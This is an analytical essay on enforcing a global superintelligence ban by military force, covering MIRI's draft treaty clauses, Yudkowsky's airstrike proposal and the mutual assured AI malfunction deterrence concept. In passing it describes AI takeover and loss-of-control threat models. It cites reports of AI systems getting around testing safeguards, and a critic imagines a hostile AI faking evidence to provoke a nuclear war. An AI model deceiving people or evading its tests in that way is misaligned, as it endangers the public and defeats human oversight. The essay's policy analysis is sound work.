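# Enforcing an International Ban on Superintelligence by Threat of Military Force

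## What a ban would forbid and why enforcing it is hard

A proposed international ban on superintelligence would forbid anyone to develop it, whatever safeguards the developer offers. Superintelligence means AI that is far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, from physics and engineering to persuasion and military planning. It would exceed artificial general intelligence (AGI), which *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a study from the Washington think tank CNAS, defines as AI that reaches human-level performance on a wide variety of tasks. Some supporters of a ban argue that states must be ready to destroy data centers that violate it, as the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky did in TIME in March 2023. Whether such a threat could work depends on what the ban would forbid and who might defy it.

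### Why a ban would start with chips

Drafters of a treaty banning superintelligence try to limit what goes into making an AI system. If the treaty outlawed only superintelligence itself, inspectors would have nothing to look for until somebody had built it, and by then the ban would have failed.

Developers make a modern AI model in a training run. A program processes an enormous amount of text, images or other data, makes predictions about it, and adjusts billions of internal numbers to make its next predictions slightly better. This takes computing power, or compute, which comes mostly from specialized chips. The largest runs use tens of thousands of chips together for weeks or months. Companies house the chips in data centers, large buildings with heavy power and cooling equipment. A data center that draws as much electricity as a town is much harder to hide than an algorithm, which fits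 on a memory stick.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded, published a draft treaty in November 2025 that shows what such limits might look like. According to MIRI's *Summary* of its fifteen articles, the draft sets its limits in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as additions. Developers would have to report any training run above 10²² FLOP and accept monitoring, and runs above 10²⁴ would be banned. A stricter ceiling of 10²³ applies to post-training, when developers refine a model they have already trained. By 2025 developers had trained about 30 models, starting with OpenAI's GPT-4, with more than 10²⁵ FLOP each, ten times the draft's limit on training. A state that joined would therefore have to halt work that its leading companies now do routinely.

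The draft would also require any cluster of chips with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost very roughly $500,000 in 2025, to move into a monitored facility. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second at its peak, and a training run might achieve 40 percent of that. At that rate, 16 H100s would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, while 10,000 would need about three days. Chips are also easier to track than most goods because so few companies are involved in making them. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates them, and the machines that TSMC uses come only from the Dutch company ASML.

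Limits on chips would become less effective over time, because better algorithms let a developer reach the same capability with less compute. MIRI's draft therefore also restricts some research, including work on more efficient training methods and faster AI chips. Research is much harder for inspectors to see than a hall full of hardware. The draft does not restrict narrow applications such as medical diagnosis and industrial automation, an exception that supporters of a ban emphasize. UNSW BusinessThink's *Putting the regulatory brakes on the AI superintelligence race*, for example, argues that AI's achievements so far in medicine, science and education did not require a machine that can outthink humanity.

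### Why one violation might be enough

Most treaties survive some cheating. In 2018 scientists reported new emissions of CFC-11, a gas banned by the ozone treaty, and researchers later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The emissions then fell, and the ozone layer kept healing because the harm was proportional to the amount of gas released. Andrea Miotti, the head of the advocacy group ControlAI, argued for a ban in the TIME article *The AI Ban We Need* (2025). The article ran with satellite images of the ozone hole as an example of a threat that the world had come together to stop.

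The comparison gives some hope for diplomacy, but it is misleading about enforcement, at least if supporters of a ban are right about the danger. MIRI's premise is that if "anyone, anywhere" builds superintelligence with present methods, the most likely outcome is catastrophe. On this view, nobody knows how to give such a system goals that people could live with, and it would not stay inside the country that built it because it could outthink everyone who tried to stop it. A June 2026 commentary for RUSI, a defense think tank in London, argues that a British ban would not protect the country from a superintelligence developed abroad, so Britain would need to build a coalition of states for a global ban.

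Suppose, for illustration, that ten actors are able to build superintelligence and that each has a 2 percent chance in any given year of trying and succeeding. The chance that none of them succeeds over a decade is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13 percent. If the yearly figure is 1 percent, the chance is still only 37 percent, even though 99 percent compliance would count as a triumph in most areas of international law. Enforcers could let some attempts begin, as long as they interrupted each one before it finished.

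Someone who thinks a careful developer could keep superintelligence under control would see a violation of the ban as a shift in power, possibly a very large one, rather than as the end of humanity. CNAS, a think tank, treats loss of control as one of five ways AGI could affect the rivalry between the United States and China, alongside economic growth, influence over information, new military capabilities and political effects. It also cautions that a state with AGI would still have to turn it into wealth and power, and might not always succeed.

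How much enforcement a ban would need depends partly on whether governments think they could control superintelligence. The RUSI commentary holds that no state has an interest in a technology that no one can control. If every government believed superintelligence was such a technology, a ban would need almost no enforcement. But a government that expects to keep control has a strong motive to cheat, and the motive grows as its rivals hold back.

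### Who might break it

Three kinds of violator would pose quite different problems.

A party that wanted to cheat would already have let inspectors in. Under MIRI's draft, it would have moved its large clusters into monitored facilities. It would have five days to respond to an inquiry about a suspected breach, and other parties could request an inspection at short notice. To evade these checks, it would need a hidden facility or a way to disguise forbidden training as permitted work. It would also risk losing benefits such as its access to chips and its rivals' restraint. A party could also leave the treaty openly. The draft requires twelve months' notice and cooperation during that time, but a government could ignore those terms. North Korea announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty at once, and it tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

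A small state that has not joined the treaty, such as a wealthy one that hosts a foreign company's data center, is not bound by the ban and does not have to allow inspections. But it almost certainly cannot make advanced chips, so the treaty's members could refuse to sell it any. They could also restrict trade and freeze its assets. If those measures failed and the members used force, the state would have few ways to retaliate unless it had a powerful protector.

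A nuclear-armed non-party could answer a strike on its territory with nuclear weapons. Nine states have them, including the United States and China, which lead the world in AI by a wide margin. The states best placed to build superintelligence are therefore among those that others can least safely attack. A nuclear-armed non-party may also be too important a trading partner to isolate, and it may be able to make its own chips, though export controls could still slow it down. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that China was trying to build its own chip supply and was probably many years behind, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). MIRI's draft agreement would begin with the United States and China, so both would be parties from the start, with other countries expected to join later.

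### Deterrence and the two kinds of early attack

Deterrence means discouraging an act in advance, and strategists distinguish two kinds. Deterrence by denial makes the act likely to fail. For example, a government has little reason to build a secret data center if it expects inspectors to find it before a training run is complete. Deterrence by punishment threatens harm beyond the failure of the act, such as a trade embargo in response to a violation. A threat to bomb an offending data center can involve both, because destroying the data center is denial and any further attack on the government or its armed forces would be punishment.

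The best-known case of deterrence by punishment is nuclear mutual assured destruction, in which each of two rivals could absorb a nuclear attack and still destroy the attacker. During the Cold War, American and Soviet missile submarines could survive a surprise attack on their homelands and retaliate from the sea. Mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), a proposal in which rivals would sabotage any state's bid for AI dominance, takes its name from mutual assured destruction.

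If deterrence fails, a state may consider attacking first. Such an attack is preemptive if it responds to an attack that is about to happen, and preventive if it responds to a danger expected later. The usual example of preemption is Israel's destruction of Egypt's air force in June 1967, while Egyptian troops were massing near the border, although historians still argue about how close Egypt was to attacking. Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq's unfinished Osirak reactor was preventive, since it was meant to stop Iraq from someday building a bomb. A strike on a half-finished training run would look more like the Osirak bombing, because a training run is not an armed attack.

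### Where things stand in December 2026

Calls for a prohibition have multiplied since the Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025, which the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, organized. Its signers, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, asked for a prohibition until there was broad scientific consensus that superintelligence could be built safely, along with strong public support. Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation objected that nobody could prove superintelligence safe without first building it. In the Marketing AI Institute's account of the argument, somebody would then have to set up an official body to build it, and a group of governments would end up in sole control of the technology. The objection applies more strongly to a prohibition that lifts once developers prove safety than to a ban that accepts no safeguards at all.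 Even that ban would face the same question if its parties considered ending it.

Miotti called for a treaty in June 2026 in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*. In a TIME article on September 23, *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026), Miotti urged governments to act now instead of waiting for "another warning shot." The same day, US lawmakers presented a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry (Barrett, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, 2026). Such a national law could not by itself bind developers in other countries, and the existing White House Accord with AI companies is voluntary even within the US.

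Governments have mostly asked for less than a ban. In September 2026, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of the most advanced AI and for a possible international oversight body, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). Their text, which Finland's president published as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), cites recent cases of AI systems getting around testing safeguards. The next day, President Trump told the United Nations that he rejected any international scheme to govern AI, as the Future of Life Institute noted when it published Aguirre's *Statement* (2026). *Finland's AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026) reports that governments and leading AI companies met in Paris on November 9 and pledged to test powerful models for dangerous capabilities and to share warnings of serious incidents.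 A developer could keep both pledges while continuing to train larger models.

The talks between the United States and China matter most for a ban. Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their officials to set up a channel for further talks. In September they agreed on a regular dialogue and a line of communication for serious incidents, although Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would qualify. The American name, a "super intelligence" dialogue, is misleading because the Trump administration uses that term for AI of every kind. The Chinese government's announcement, which appears in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), calls it a dialogue on AI.

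The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on November 19 and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump said they had discussed superintelligence but not how to define it. Bessent added that both sides wanted a human involved in any major military operation. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that on the same trip Trump again opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety.

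MIRI outlines steps toward its treaty, starting with joint promises about the use of AI, followed by secure channels between officials and advance notice of large training runs, and ending with verifiable limits on training. Washington and Beijing now have a channel but have announced no talks on limits. AsiaOne expected the next Trump-Xi meeting, in Miami in mid-December, to focus mainly on tariffs.

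## From the 2023 call for airstrikes to a draft treaty clause

In late March 2023 the Future of Life Institute released an open letter that asked AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Yudkowsky did not sign, because he thought the letter asked for far too little. He published his response, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, in TIME on March 29. Much of the later debate about enforcing a ban by force goes back to the article's statement that governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike."

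### What the article proposed

The airstrike came near the end of a longer list of measures. Yudkowsky wanted an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. Governments would shut down every large cluster of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that developers use to train AI, and track every GPU sold. They would also cap the compute for a training run and lower the cap as algorithms improved. Yudkowsky considered one exemption, for AI trained only on problems in biology and not on text from the internet, but he would have dropped it if it complicated matters.

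Countries would then sign agreements to stop the forbidden work from moving abroad. Under the proposal, if intelligence agencies found that a country outside the agreements was building a GPU cluster, the signatories should fear a "shooting conflict between nations" less than a breach of the ban, and should be ready to bomb the site. The proposal also called on governments to state explicitly that preventing extinction by AI took priority over preventing a full nuclear exchange, and that nuclear-armed allies would accept some risk of such an exchange to make large training runs less likely.

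Yudkowsky later wrote that TIME gave him one day to produce the article. In it, he did not specify how large a cluster would have to be to warrant a strike, who would order the strike, how much evidence they would need or what warning the target would get.

### The argument for a strike

The case for the airstrike rests on five premises:

1. If anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's, everyone on Earth will die.
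2. A state outside the ban could build it.
3. Diplomacy, sanctions and export controls may fail to stop that state.
4. Destroying the data center would stop it, or delay it long enough to matter.
5. War, even with some risk of a nuclear exchange, is a smaller danger than letting the project finish.

If all five are true, the members of a ban should be willing to strike.

Yudkowsky's case for airstrikes depends mostly on his prediction that superintelligence would kill everyone. He argued that researchers would get only one real attempt at controlling something much smarter than themselves, since a failure would leave nobody alive to learn from it. He thought making superintelligence safe could easily take 30 years. Many people who worry about AI give lower odds of disaster. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) report in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial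 Superintelligence* that many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10 percent.

A rough calculation shows how much these odds matter. Let *p* be the chance that the target's project would kill everyone if left alone, *s* the chance that a strike would prevent this, and *q* the chance that the strike would start a nuclear war. If extinction would kill *E* people and a nuclear war would kill *N*, a strike saves lives on average when *p* × *s* × *E* is greater than *q* × *N*. Suppose a strike has a 50 percent chance of working, extinction would kill 8 billion people and a nuclear war would kill 2 billion. If *p* is 90 percent, the strike prevents 3.6 billion deaths on average, which is more than the war would cause even if it were certain. If *p* is 10 percent, the strike saves lives on average only when the chance of nuclear war is below 20 percent. If *p* is 1 percent,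 that limit falls to 2 percent.

People who care about future generations would accept a higher risk of war than this, because extinction would prevent those generations from existing, while people who expect large benefits from superintelligence would accept a lower risk. But *p* is the danger from one particular data center, which may be much lower than the danger from AI in general. A cluster too small to produce superintelligence poses almost no direct threat, even if Yudkowsky is right about everything else. The argument for bombing it would have to be that tolerating one breach encourages bigger ones.

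Milder measures may fail, as UN sanctions did when North Korea kept building nuclear weapons through years of them. Still, a critic on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many users worry about AI risk, pointed out that a world alarmed enough to risk nuclear war would be very different from ours. Its governments could spend hundreds of billions of dollars on safety research, and they could cut a holdout off from chips and perhaps from the internet. These options might not stop a determined government, but they make it less likely that bombing would become the only option left, and they lower the estimate of *p* that the argument depends on.

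### How people read it

Business Insider led with Yudkowsky's call to shut everything down. VICE's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* said he wanted the world to "threaten to nuke countries" that would not stop their research. The VICE headline is blunt but fair, since Yudkowsky's article treated extinction by AI as a greater danger than a full nuclear exchange. The claim about nuking countries is wrong, because his article proposed an airstrike and accepted a risk of nuclear retaliation.

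Yudkowsky clarified this in a note he added on March 31. He wrote that the strike should be conventional, that it should go ahead even if the target had nuclear weapons and threatened to use them, and that the taboo against using nuclear weapons first still made sense to him. He gave the example of Britain, the United States and China agreeing that large training runs could kill everyone, while Russia builds a large GPU cluster and vows to answer any attack with nuclear weapons. He argued that the allies should then announce well in advance that they will strike anyway, because the worst outcome would be for Russia to wrongly expect them to back down. He thought this would hold even if the allies were mistaken about AI, because it depends only on what they believe and how they will act.

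He returned to the subject in April 2026, after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky (2026) repeated that a conventional missile would be enough for any data center and that the proposal did not require nuclear weapons. A commenter on the piece then quoted an old spoken remark in which Yudkowsky had imagined a treaty committing the United States and China to use nuclear weapons over a Russian GPU cluster. Yudkowsky had already withdrawn the remark and apologized for it, explaining that he had been speaking off the cuff about what a surviving world might look like. Hostile journalists were therefore not the only source of the misreading, although the article itself does not support it.

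The attack on Altman's home raised a different worry, that talk of airstrikes might encourage violence by private individuals. Yudkowsky had distinguished lawful from unlawful force in a note of March 30, 2023, where he also admitted that enforcing a treaty could mean sanctions that starve families or a war that kills people. In 2026 he argued that, morality aside, private violence could not prevent superintelligence. If one company collapsed, he reasoned, others would buy its chips and hire its researchers, and stopping 5 percent of AI research would slightly delay everyone's death rather than save 5 percent of humanity. He argued that force could work only if it applied everywhere and people could foresee and avoid it, as they avoid prison by paying taxes.

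Some readers objected that an argument against violence based on its futility seemed to permit violence that would succeed. Yudkowsky denied this and pointed them to an older essay on why ends don't justify means among humans. Another commenter doubted that states use force as predictably as he suggested, since governments also use violence capriciously and make exceptions to their own rules. This second criticism affects how a ban should be written. If force is acceptable because governments can predict and avoid it, the ban has to specify what would trigger a strike and how they can prevent one.

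### Two objections to the threat

The ban would let its members attack states that had never agreed to it. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the TIME article knew of no treaty that allowed force against a state outside it, unless that state attacked first. Yudkowsky had conceded that most agreements bind only the states that sign them, and he called his proposal "extraordinary." He offered Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor as a precedent. The commenter replied that the bombing broke international law and that no treaty had authorized it, but thought Israel had made the right decision. Osirak is also an awkward precedent because Israel was outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty when it attacked Iraq, which was a member.

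Another critic on the forum objected on moral grounds. In the critic's hypothetical, a small country such as Uganda builds an AI system to find a cure for a disease that plagues its people. Foreign governments, with which it has no agreement, order it to stop and bomb it when it refuses. Defenders of the proposal answered that consent matters less when the danger crosses borders. They said a state that had never signed the Biological Weapons Convention could still expect a forceful response if it started to make a pandemic virus. In his 2026 essay, Yudkowsky similarly argues that a product that endangers only its willing customers is their own business, but one that kills people on the other side of the planet is a matter for treaties. This principle is plausible, but it does not justify bombing a harmless medical project. To justify that, the enforcers would also have to argue that they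 could not tell the project from a dangerous one, or that allowing any exceptions would be too risky.

The other objection is that the policy amounts to nuclear brinkmanship. The critic who raised the Ugandan case also imagined China giving the United States six months to dismantle OpenAI and ban AI research, and threatening to bomb data centers in Silicon Valley if it refused. The critic put the chance of American compliance below 1 percent, because Washington would suspect a bluff and expect any concession to invite further demands. It might well hide its data centers and speed up its research. When the deadline passed, China would have to back down, which would make its threat worthless, or attack a nuclear power. A treaty among other countries would not change this for a nuclear-armed state that had refused to join. The critic also worried that a hostile AI could exploit the policy by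 faking evidence of a secret cluster so that nuclear powers would fight over it.

Defenders replied that an ultimatum from a single rival is a poor model for a treaty. The members of a ban would accept the same limits they imposed on others, so complying would not give any single member an advantage. Their demand would also concern a single activity, and they would publish it years before anyone broke it. These differences make it easier for a government to comply without humiliation, but they do less to reduce the suspicion that the threat is a bluff.

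Yudkowsky answers that suspicion by calling for clarity, arguing that many wars began because one side did not understand what the other would fight over. In 2026 he suggested that Hitler invaded Poland partly because he took polite British warnings as conciliatory. A commenter on *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* disputed this account, saying that Hitler relied on his foreign minister, Joachim von Ribbentrop, who had convinced himself and Hitler that the British were bluffing. If so, Hitler received the warning but did not believe it, and plainer language might not have helped.

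### The treaty that accompanied the 2025 book

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. The book's website carries *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which specifies much of what the TIME article left open. Its drafters describe it as an illustration and admit that they are not experts in international law. Similar agreements often leave the use of force unstated. The drafters included it because they consider deterrence central to the treaty and because a written clause can also limit what the enforcers do.

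The draft treaty sets up an International Superintelligence Agency with an Executive Council of 15 members. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council each get a seat, and the parties elect the other ten. If the council can't reach consensus within 24 hours, it decides by majority vote. No member has a veto, so the other members could outvote Russia or the United States.

The first rule that could lead to force limits unmonitored clusters to 16 H100s, a limit that also appears in MIRI's November 2025 draft. Machines in different buildings count as one cluster if they are joined by a fast enough connection or work on the same task. The drafters chose 16 partly because few individuals own that many. They also calculated that 16 H100s would need about a week to reach 10²² operations, where reporting begins, and two years to reach the prohibited 10²⁴. The two-year figure is shorter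 than the five years estimated earlier because the drafters assume less precise arithmetic, which is faster.

The draft defines superintelligence as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could prove that a half-trained model meets this definition, so the draft legally presumes that any AI development exceeding the training limits without the agency's authorization is an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever its purpose. The agency can authorize exceptions for medical technology or self-driving cars, but only for parties to the treaty. If a hospital in a country that had not joined exceeded the limits, its model would fall under the same presumption as a military project.

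Parties would have 120 days to gather their clusters into declared facilities and give the agency a register of their locations, which they would update every 90 days. The drafters acknowledge that gathering the chips together would also make them easier to destroy. They cite Iran, which agreed in 2015 to keep its working centrifuges at Natanz and Fordow. Both sites were attacked in June 2025. That example might discourage governments from joining. In return for accepting these terms, parties could buy and use AI chips under supervision, while other states would normally get none.

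A party that suspects another of cheating can notify it under Article XI, on disputes. The accused state must acknowledge the message within 36 hours and explain itself within five days, compared with the ten days the Chemical Weapons Convention allows for such an answer. If the explanation is unsatisfactory, the complaining state can go to the Executive Council, which may demand more monitoring, make the offender give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "protective actions". The draft uses that term for sabotage, seizure or military force against forbidden AI development.

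Under Article X, any party can request a challenge inspection of a suspected site. If a majority of the council agrees, the host must let inspectors in within 24 hours. In the meantime, officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. The host and the requesting state must both approve the inspectors, who are chosen from lists the agency keeps ready. A party faces at most 20 such inspections a year unless the council raises the limit.

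### When the treaty would allow force

Article XII, on protective actions, starts from the claims that superintelligence anywhere would threaten every party and that self-defense under Article 51 of the UN Charter may require preemptive action. Most of the strikes it allows would be preventive rather than preemptive.

A party to the treaty may act when it has "credible evidence" that a state or anyone else is carrying out activities aimed at superintelligence in breach of the treaty's main limits, or imminently intends to. The target need not be a party. The action must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Except in urgent situations, the acting state must first try milder measures, such as trade restrictions or economic sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. It may then carry out cyber sabotage, seize chips, launch military attacks on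 AI hardware, or disable other facilities that directly support the forbidden work.

During the operation, the acting state must keep harm to civilians and essential services as low as practical, though the draft makes this duty "subject to mission requirements." The state may not use the operation as a pretext to take territory or resources, change a government or pursue wider military aims, and it may not permanently occupy or annex any land. When the operation begins, or as soon afterwards as security allows, the state must publish a statement explaining the operation's protective purpose and identifying the activities and assets it is targeting. In the statement, the state must also set out the conditions for stopping and promise to stop once they are met.

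The operation must end immediately if the agency certifies that the forbidden activity has ceased, the target verifiably surrenders or destroys its chips and other key assets, or the acting state tells the agency that the threat has abated. Other parties promise not to treat a "measured" action as a provocation or an act of aggression, and not to answer it with reprisals or sanctions. The Executive Council reviews every action afterwards and reports to the Conference of the Parties, in which each member state has one vote. If the council finds that the action was unnecessary, disproportionate or badly targeted, it can impose the same penalties on the acting state as on a treaty violator.

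A government cannot escape these provisions by withdrawing from the treaty. During its twelve months' notice, it must remove its large clusters and chipmaking equipment or make them permanently unusable. After it withdraws, it can still be subject to protective actions, like any other non-party.

The draft is far more specific than the TIME article about what triggers force and how force must end. It has no equivalent of the article's passage on accepting the risk of nuclear war. Article XII does not explicitly rule out nuclear weapons, although the requirement of proportionality would weigh heavily against them and the drafters' notes refer to "narrowly targeted airstrikes." Because Yudkowsky has had to spend years correcting the misreading that he called for nuclear strikes, a sentence ruling out nuclear weapons would seem worthwhile.

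### How the November 2025 agreement differs

Two months later, Scher and colleagues at MIRI wrote the agreement whose compute limits were discussed earlier. It keeps most of the book draft's wording on force and mainly changes who makes decisions.

| Provision | Book's draft treaty | Scher and colleagues' agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Council | 15 members, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council | The United States and China, with others possibly joining later |
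| Decisions | Majority vote if consensus fails within 24 hours | Consensus only |
| Ordering a challenge inspection | Majority of the council | Consensus of the council |
| Access for inspectors | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours |
| Answering a complaint | Acknowledge within 36 hours, explain within five days | The same |
| Checking compliance | The agency, using intelligence that parties supply | A technical body, plus separate American and Chinese efforts that receive all its information |
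| Starting a protective action | Any party with credible evidence | Any party with credible evidence |
| Review afterwards | Council, which reports to all parties | Council alone |

The smaller council is more realistic, because neither the United States nor China is likely to let a majority of other countries decide whether inspectors may enter its military facilities. Scher and colleagues also give the two countries considerable control over routine supervision. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to give written approval before a training run of between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations could start. In the book's draft, a run counts as approved if the agency does not respond within 30 days.

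But because the council decides by consensus, either country could block an inspection of its own territory or a finding that it had broken the agreement. The separate verification efforts are meant to make up for this, since each country could rely on its own spies and satellites. But if American intelligence found a secret Chinese training run, the council could do nothing without China's vote, and the United States would have to choose between accepting the breach and acting alone.

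Scher and colleagues expect enforcement to begin with export controls, then move to diplomacy and economic sanctions, and only later to more disruptive measures. They admit it is hard to predict how well these would work. They also foresee that leaders might one day weigh the risk of a rival's secret project against the risk of cancelling the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) published the agreement again in July, in the proceedings of a conference on AI safety and ethics, and still found no political will to adopt it.

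### A secret data center

Suppose Arden, an invented country without nuclear weapons, has joined the book's version of the treaty. A technician tells the agency that a warehouse there contains 20,000 undeclared chips as powerful as H100s. Satellite images show new cooling equipment on the roof. At the training speed assumed earlier for H100s, the cluster could reach the treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations in about 35 hours. It would reach 10²⁵, the scale of GPT-4, in two weeks and 10²⁶ in nearly five months.

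A neighbor files a complaint on the day training begins. Arden may wait 36 hours to acknowledge it, by which time the run has passed the legal limit, and may take until the end of the fifth day to explain. Arden claims the warehouse stores video. The neighbor asks for an inspection, the council spends a day seeking consensus and then votes in favor, and Arden has another day to open the doors. By then seven days have passed, and the run has reached about 5 × 10²⁴. If the neighbor had asked for an inspection immediately, the inspectors could have arrived after two days.

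If the inspectors find the run, the council can order Arden to give up the chips. If Arden refuses to let them in, other parties can impose sanctions, freeze its assets and take the matter to the Security Council. If all this fails, a party may destroy the data center. That party then publishes its statement and ends its attack when the agency confirms that the training has ended. Arden has already promised not to retaliate against a measured action. At every stage before the strike, Arden could have ended the crisis by shutting down the cluster and letting the inspectors confirm the shutdown.

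Now suppose that Arden never joined, and that it smuggled the chips in. The deadlines of 36 hours and five days apply only to complaints against parties. The council can ask Arden for information, but Arden has no obligation to reply or to open its sites within 24 hours. Its neighbors already refuse to sell it chips, so they can't threaten to cut off sales. They can still try sanctions and the Security Council, where a permanent member could veto any action. Any party may attack after that, or sooner if it considers the situation urgent.

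Arden might avoid this by inviting inspectors voluntarily, and a sensible party would probably offer it the chance, but the draft does not require parties to do so. It also gives Arden no set time to answer the evidence and no part in the review that follows. Yet the agency will know far less about a country it has never inspected, so the case for hearing from an accused country before a strike is stronger if that country is not a party to the treaty.

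### Where the clauses are weak

Any party can decide for itself that the evidence is credible and that the situation is too urgent for sanctions. The draft does not define either term, and the public statement must name the targets but need not include the evidence. In 2003 the United States and Britain invaded Iraq after presenting intelligence about weapons of mass destruction that turned out not to exist. Under Article XII, a government in the same position could sincerely believe it had met every condition. A government that wanted to cripple a rival's AI industry could also use the wording to justify an attack.

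The obvious remedy is to require a council vote before any military action. The drafters worry that this would be too slow, and note that no treaty can stop a state from doing what it thinks its security requires. In Arden's case, though, a vote would have taken one day, while a very large training run would take months. A cluster of a million chips could reach 10²⁶ operations in about three days, so a one-day delay would be serious there. A treaty could require prior approval except for action against clusters above a certain size, which would narrow the emergency exception considerably.

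Under the present draft, the council judges the strike only after it has happened. Its review might make a government more careful, and the threat of losing chips or facing sanctions could matter to a middle-sized country, though it would matter less to a permanent member of the Security Council. In the version by Scher and colleagues, nothing bars the acting state from taking part in the review, and decisions need consensus. The council could therefore condemn an American strike only if the United States agreed.

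The promise not to retaliate is weakest where it would be most useful, with the country that has been attacked. A party that has just lost a data center can argue that its promise never applied because the attack was not "measured" or the evidence was false. A country outside the treaty has made no such promise, though its allies may have. An ally that also had a defense pact with the target could then be committed both to defending it and to tolerating the attack.

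The drafters mention some ways to depend less on bombing. The United States and China could install switches in each other's data centers that permanently disable the chips, or they could keep important hardware in third countries that would confiscate it if either side withdrew. New chips could stop working unless several governments kept renewing their licenses. All of these need the cooperation of the state they are meant to restrain, at least at first. The parties would still have only the measures in Article XII against a nuclear-armed country that makes its own chips and has never joined, and that country would have made no promise about how it would respond.

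## Mutual assured AI malfunction: deterrence without a treaty

A treaty gives its members little leverage over a nuclear-armed state that makes its own chips and refuses to join. *Superintelligence Strategy*, a March 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, starts with such states and argues that great powers would not need a treaty to stop a dangerous AI project in a rival country. Any of them would sabotage a rival that seemed about to dominate the others through AI, and each would hesitate to seek that dominance because it would expect to be sabotaged. The paper calls this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM.

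Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit. Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang ran Scale AI at the time, a company that supplies data for training models. Besides deterrence, they want governments to keep advanced chips and models away from terrorists, and to compete by making chips at home and adopting AI in their armed forces, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49*. They are not asking the United States to stop developing AI.

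### Why a state would sabotage a rival's project

Suppose Washington learns that China is close to building superintelligence. If China keeps control of it, China could use it against the United States. If China loses control, the United States is in danger along with everyone else. Either outcome threatens the United States, so Washington has a reason to disable the project before it succeeds. Beijing would reason the same way about an American project.

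This argument is easier for a government to accept than Yudkowsky's, because fear of either a Chinese victory or an accident is enough. A president who thinks talk of extinction is nonsense may still fear a Chinese victory.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that superhuman AI scientists and engineers could give one state a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its rivals could no longer resist. For example, that state might build missile defenses good enough to stop nuclear retaliation. Promises to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes would not help much, since Russia, for instance, would hardly rely on such a promise from the United States.

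The researchers Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney objected that the United States and China are probably only months apart in AI, which does not sound like a decisive gap. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems build their successors without human involvement, could turn a short lead into a long one. If a recursion makes research ten times faster and the rival is six months behind, the leader will have done five years of work at the old pace by the time the rival starts its own recursion. If research only doubles in speed, the leader will have done one year of work, and the rival might survive that. The argument therefore depends heavily on how much a recursion would speed up research, which nobody has measured.

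A recursion would also leave humans with little oversight of the systems AI was designing, making loss of control more likely. Hendrycks and Khoja single out recursion as the activity most worth deterring because it could plausibly lead to either dominance or disaster.

### The escalation ladder

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe an escalation ladder of increasingly severe actions. It starts with espionage and moves up to covert sabotage, overt cyberattacks, and then kinetic (physical) attacks on data centers. In dire circumstances, states might go on to broader hostilities and threaten things unrelated to AI.

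"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that kinetic attacks are probably unnecessary, because milder sabotage could disrupt a project with less diplomatic damage. The TIME article, by contrast, went from diplomacy to an airstrike with little in between. But the option of more severe attacks still matters even if nobody uses it, because a government undeterred by a cyberattack has to consider what its rival will do next.

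Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research organization, doubted that this would deter anyone. A state loses its project whether it gives it up or suffers sabotage, so it might as well try. Denial alone is a weak deterrent when the prize is large. For example, if a government thinks victory would be worth 50 times what the project costs, trying is worthwhile on average unless the chance of sabotage succeeding is above 98 percent.

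Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if a rival races anyway. Rising interference would show the rival how far others were prepared to go, and the rival would have to spend money on protection instead of research. If others threatened the worst sabotage only against a recursion, the rival might choose a safer method. A government that ignored every warning and refused to negotiate would also make its intentions clear. Hendrycks and Khoja believe that no state would race at all costs against such a response, but their arguments give good reason to expect delay and less reason to expect restraint.

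### What would keep the regime stable

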